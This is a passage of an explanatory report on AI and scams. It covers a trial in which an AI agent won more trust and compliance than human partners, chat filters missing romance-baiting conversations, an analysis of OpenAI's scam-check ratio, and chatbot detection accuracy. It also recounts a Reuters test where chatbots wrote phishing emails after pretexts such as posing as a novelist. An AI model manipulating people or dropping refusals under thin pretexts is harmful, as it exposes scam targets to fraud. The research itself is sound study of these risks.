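Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI (p = 0.007), and one described its company as "almost addictive". When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but it might also mean that a warning beforehand would have protected many of them.

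The comparison may overstate how well the AI did. The human partners were recruits from a university with six hours of training, so they had less practice than a scammer who has done the job for months. They also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial did not test whether an AI could hold a stranger's attention. Installing a free app also does not show that someone would hand over their savings. On the other hand, the agent used models from early 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

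An automated scammer would also be hard to catch by checking one message at a time. The researchers ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged some of them, but only by misclassifying innocent remarks, for example as harassment. Friendly messages contain nothing for such a filter to flag, which helps explain why OpenAI's investigators look at a user's behavior over time.

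The interviews support the "existing playbooks" conclusion for scam centers' use of AI in 2025. The conclusion offers limited reassurance, however, because the AI agent in the trial also followed an existing playbook and needed no worker to type the messages. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids on compounds to push gangs toward automation, with senior scammers still controlling the final theft. "Date Bait", which OpenAI described two months after the study appeared, already used a chatbot to greet targets and people to collect the money.

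## The estimate that ChatGPT identifies scams more often than it serves them

Both scam workers and their targets paste scam messages into ChatGPT. The targets want to find out whether a text, an offer or a phone call is genuine, which OpenAI calls a scam check. In the October 2025 threat report, Nimmo and his co-authors estimated that people used ChatGPT to spot scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for fraud. They gave the estimate in both the summary and the scam chapter but did not explain how they reached it.

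### Where the figure came from

The earliest version of the estimate is in *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from late September 2025. It attributes two figures to Jack Stubbs: people worldwide sent ChatGPT around 15 million messages a month to check for scams, and three people used it to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it.

In a talk that OpenAI hosted on October 1, Stubbs said the ratio came from analysis done over the previous couple of weeks. He said the analysis had found "up to three times as many" scam-detection interactions as interactions with scammers. He then put this "in more accessible terms" as three people for every scammer's attempt, which is a different comparison because it counts people instead of scam-detection interactions.

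Nimmo's own contribution was small. In the conversation OpenAI hosted on October 7, Sciutto brought up the ratio, hesitating between four to one and three to one before settling on three. Nimmo answered "that's absolutely right" and said people were asking about suspicious messages "on a scale of millions of times a month". He didn't repeat or explain the ratio. He shares responsibility for the wording in the report, but OpenAI has publicly credited the 15 million figure and the original estimate to Stubbs.

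The wording of the estimate changed as others repeated it. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), OpenAI's summary of Stubbs's talk, left out "up to". Scripps News also left it out, and compared identifying scams with creating them. Taken literally, creating scams would exclude much of the translation that scammers use ChatGPT for.

| Version | Use against scams | Use by scammers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
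| OpenAI newsletter | People protecting themselves | Attempts at misuse | Three |
| Stubbs's talk for OpenAI | Interactions | Interactions | Up to three |
| Dreazen | Interactions | Attempts at misuse | Three |
| OpenAI threat report | Uses to identify scams | Uses for scams | Up to three |
| Scripps News | Uses to identify scams | Uses to create scams | Three |

### What the ratio counts

Counting people instead of messages could change the ratio a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI counted messages on both sides and the ratio was exactly three. The 15 million scam-check messages would then imply 5 million messages from scammers. If each person checking for scams sent three messages a month and each scammer sent 100, there would be 5 million people checking and 50,000 scammers. The ratio would be 100 if counted in people, compared with three in messages.

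A scam center worker who translates chats all day probably sends far more messages than someone who pastes in one suspicious text, so counting people would make ChatGPT look better than counting messages. It is less clear how counting "attempts" would compare, because an attempt could mean one prompt or a fraud that lasts for weeks.

"Up to three" is also only a maximum. The true ratio could be two, or it could be a half, which would mean scammers use ChatGPT more than people checking for scams do. OpenAI presumably had a range in mind with three at the top, but it didn't publish the bottom. It also published the estimate without a definition of a scam check, a counting method or an error rate.

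The missing error rate matters most for the count of scammers' messages. If OpenAI detected a fraction *d* of them, a measured ratio of 3 would correspond to a true ratio of 3*d*. In the same illustration, if OpenAI detected half, scammers would have sent 10 million messages and the true ratio would be 1.5. If it detected a third, they would have sent 15 million and the ratio would be 1. Below a third, ChatGPT would be handling more messages from scammers than from people checking for scams.

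OpenAI probably misses a good deal of scam use. People who check a message tend to say what they are doing, often by typing "is this a scam?" But a scammer who wants a translation has no reason to mention fraud, so the request is ambiguous and easy to miss. In a 2026 Fox News interview, *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Stubbs called basic translation the most common misuse he saw.

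The count of scam checks could also contain errors. A scammer who asks whether his own draft looks suspicious might be counted as a worried recipient, and someone who asks what a strange letter means might not be counted as checking for a scam. These errors could partly cancel out. But scammers have a strong reason to hide, so their use of ChatGPT is likely to be undercounted. OpenAI may have adjusted its estimate for this, but it hasn't said so.

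### Why the checks may matter more than the bans

Stubbs said in his talk that giving everyone an easy, reliable checker would prevent far more harm than banning scammers from OpenAI's products. This is his main argument for scam checks, and it doesn't depend on the ratio. Scammers can get around a ban, but someone who has learned to paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT can use it against any scam, including those made without ChatGPT, which OpenAI's count of scam use leaves out.

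People can also check a suspected scam early. Stubbs told Fox News that intercepting a scam at first contact, the ping, reduces harm the most. At that point the target hasn't paid anything and isn't yet attached to an invented girlfriend or a growing balance of fake earnings.

Nimmo described one such check to Sciutto. An OpenAI investigator had received a text offering £300 a day for two hours of clicking "like" on TikTok. ChatGPT pointed out that TikTok doesn't recruit through cold texts, that the message had too many emojis, and that the sender had addressed it to about 19 people while claiming to be impressed by the recipient's résumé.

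That was an employee trying out his company's product, but OpenAI also found evidence among ordinary users. For every scam operation in its October report, OpenAI saw ChatGPT help people identify that scam. It didn't say how many people this involved, or how many others ChatGPT had wrongly reassured.

Scam checks could save people a lot of money even if they rarely prevented a loss. According to OpenAI's newsletter, the average victim of an investment scam in the US lost $9,000 in 2024. If just one in 10,000 of the monthly scam-check messages prevented a loss of that size, ChatGPT would save people $13.5 million a month. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real one.

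However, the people most at risk may not be the ones asking. In a September 2025 survey of 1,034 US adults by the polling company TrueDot, which OpenAI used for the newsletter, 78% of older Americans were concerned about scams but only 16% had used AI to help spot one. Among all adults, 68% were concerned and 36% had used AI this way. When Sciutto raised this problem, Nimmo replied that OpenAI looks at the traffic and not at who is asking. Anyone who asks is also already suspicious, and some would have ignored the message without ChatGPT's help.

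### How well chatbots spot scams

A check's value also depends on whether the answer is right. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) tested four models on 175,430 scam conversations that people had posted to Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked each model to answer only "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM". OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 18.8% of the scams "NOT SCAM". At that rate, a million checks of real scams would give 188,000 wrong answers.

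GPT-5 also declined to judge 6,149 conversations, or about 3.5%, because of profanity or other "inappropriate content". Lu and Butler noted that a scammer could exploit this by adding a swear word. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, missed only 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the innocent conversations. A Mistral model specially trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of them, which would make it useless in practice.

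All four models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, which start with a message apparently meant for somebody else. Romance scams were also difficult, while fake postal and road-toll notices were much easier because they reuse a few templates. Wrong-number scams are a problem for Stubbs's argument about early checks, because a friendly first message gives a chatbot as little evidence of a scam as it gives a content filter. By the time the scammer brings up an investment, the target may no longer want to ask a chatbot about it.

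The true miss rate may be lower than 18.8%, because Lu and Butler treated every conversation in their Reddit collection as a scam. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,270 posts from one of the same Reddit forums. The labelers judged 716 to be scams, 118 clean and 436 uncertain. These posts all came from users who had asked "Is this a scam?", so they were probably more ambiguous than the forum as a whole. Still, some of GPT-5's apparent misses may have been correct answers.

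Lu and Butler also didn't let the models explain their answers, whereas a ChatGPT user can ask follow-up questions. But the innocent conversations in their test were general chats, which are easier to recognize as harmless than a real payment reminder from a bank.

Topcuoglu and colleagues did include such awkward cases. They tested nine models on 2,742 messages from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers who sent in screenshots, and let the models answer "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". With a simple prompt, an OpenAI model they call ChatGPT 4o1, apparently o1, performed best. It caught 92% of the scams but recognized only 58% of the clean messages, and 64% of its answers were right overall. The overall figure slightly understates how useful the model was, because calling an uncertain message a scam counted as an error even though it would usually do the user little harm. A false alarm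 about a clean message can do more harm, for instance if it makes someone ignore a genuine warning from their bank.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, recognized only 11% of the clean messages as clean. Adding a list of 12 common signs of a scam raised that to 57%, and increased the share of scams it caught from 83% to 92%. The same list slightly lowered the best model's overall score, so no single prompt suited every model.

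GPT-5 missed too many scams in the first test and o1 raised too many false alarms in the second, so the two studies don't give a single accuracy rate for ChatGPT. Both tested older models, and newer ones may do better. The alternatives are also weak, so a chatbot that misses a fifth of scams could still be the best tool many people have. Lu and Butler extracted 31,288 links from scam messages and looked them up in VirusTotal, which combines results from more than 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal had no previous analysis of 22,344 of them, and 64% of the rest had no flags from any engine.

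### Chatbots that write the scam

The same models can also write convincing scam messages. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or revealing private information. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers, reprinted the investigation with a note on its methods.

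The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters made the purpose clear, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a simple excuse, such as a claim to be a novelist or a phishing researcher. GPT-5 first replied that the request was for a scam that could cause real harm, but after the tester wrote "Please help", it produced three fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert links. The refusals were also inconsistent. ChatGPT turned down one request from a supposed novelist, then complied in a new session a few minutes later.

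The reporters chose nine of the most persuasive emails from several dozen that five of the chatbots had written. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, sent several to each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. Two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks, while none from ChatGPT or DeepSeek did. The study was too small to compare chatbots, and the reporters had picked the emails by hand, so these results don't show that ChatGPT's emails are safer.

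The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it also can't show that AI made the messages more persuasive. Reuters cited the security company Proofpoint's finding that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails its clients sent to employees had succeeded. The two percentages aren't comparable, because Proofpoint counted emails while Reuters counted people who had each received several.

The test does show how easily a scam can stay out of OpenAI's count. A fundraising appeal for a small charity looks legitimate, and the person who asked for it only has to add a link. If a criminal sent the appeal to 10,000 people, it would still be one use of ChatGPT.

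### What a count of uses leaves out

Suppose three of those 10,000 recipients asked ChatGPT about the email. The three scam checks for one scam use would match OpenAI's estimate, but the other 9,997 people would have had no help from ChatGPT. More scam messages would also mean more worried recipients, so scam checks could increase simply because fraud was increasing. This applies mainly to bulk messages, because when scammers use ChatGPT to translate a private conversation, each use normally concerns one target.

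The ratio could also rise because scammers had switched to other tools. AARP, the US organization for people over 50, has warned that criminals use underworld tools such as FraudGPT as well as ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding operators who used several companies' models. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a comment on OpenAI's June report, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that malicious users would run AI on their own computers by the following year. Companies like OpenAI would then no longer see the activity that such reports describe.

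That hasn't fully happened, since OpenAI was still finding scam networks on ChatGPT in July 2026. But we can't tell from those cases how many other groups had already left. If half of the scammers moved to local models and defrauded as many people as before, OpenAI's ratio would double. Successful bans would also raise it, whether the banned scammers gave up or changed tools.

Counting uses also gives every use equal weight. One translated message might persuade a retiree to transfer her savings, while someone else might ask ChatGPT to check a text they were about to delete anyway. To compare the harm with the benefit, OpenAI would need to know what people did after they got an answer, and it can't see their payments.

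Crime reports wouldn't fill the gap either. In a 2026 survey of 58,900 adults across 42 markets, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nonprofit that brings together governments, companies and consumer groups, found that 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year. Only 3% had reported a scam to the authorities.

### Partnerships, but no newer figure

OpenAI has since put more effort into promoting scam checks. In September 2025 it announced a multi-year program with AARP's Older Adults Technology Services, beginning with a tutorial by Stubbs on using ChatGPT to spot scams. The program makes sense given how few older Americans had tried this, but OpenAI's announcements don't show whether more of them now do.

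On December 2, 2025, OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. In the announcement, Will McCants, OpenAI's head of intelligence and investigations, said the company's tools were "increasingly good" at spotting scams, but he gave no accuracy figures. In 2026 the two organizations launched Scam.org, an AI-powered site that supports victims in more than 50 languages and lets them report scams to the alliance. OpenAI also signed an industry accord on online fraud. Stubbs hoped it would lead companies to share more information.

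Neither the alliance's announcement nor Stubbs's 2026 interview updated the ratio. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a separate web version of the October scam chapter, still gives "up to three times" as the company's "current estimate". That estimate appears to rest on the same few weeks of analysis that Stubbs described in the autumn of 2025.
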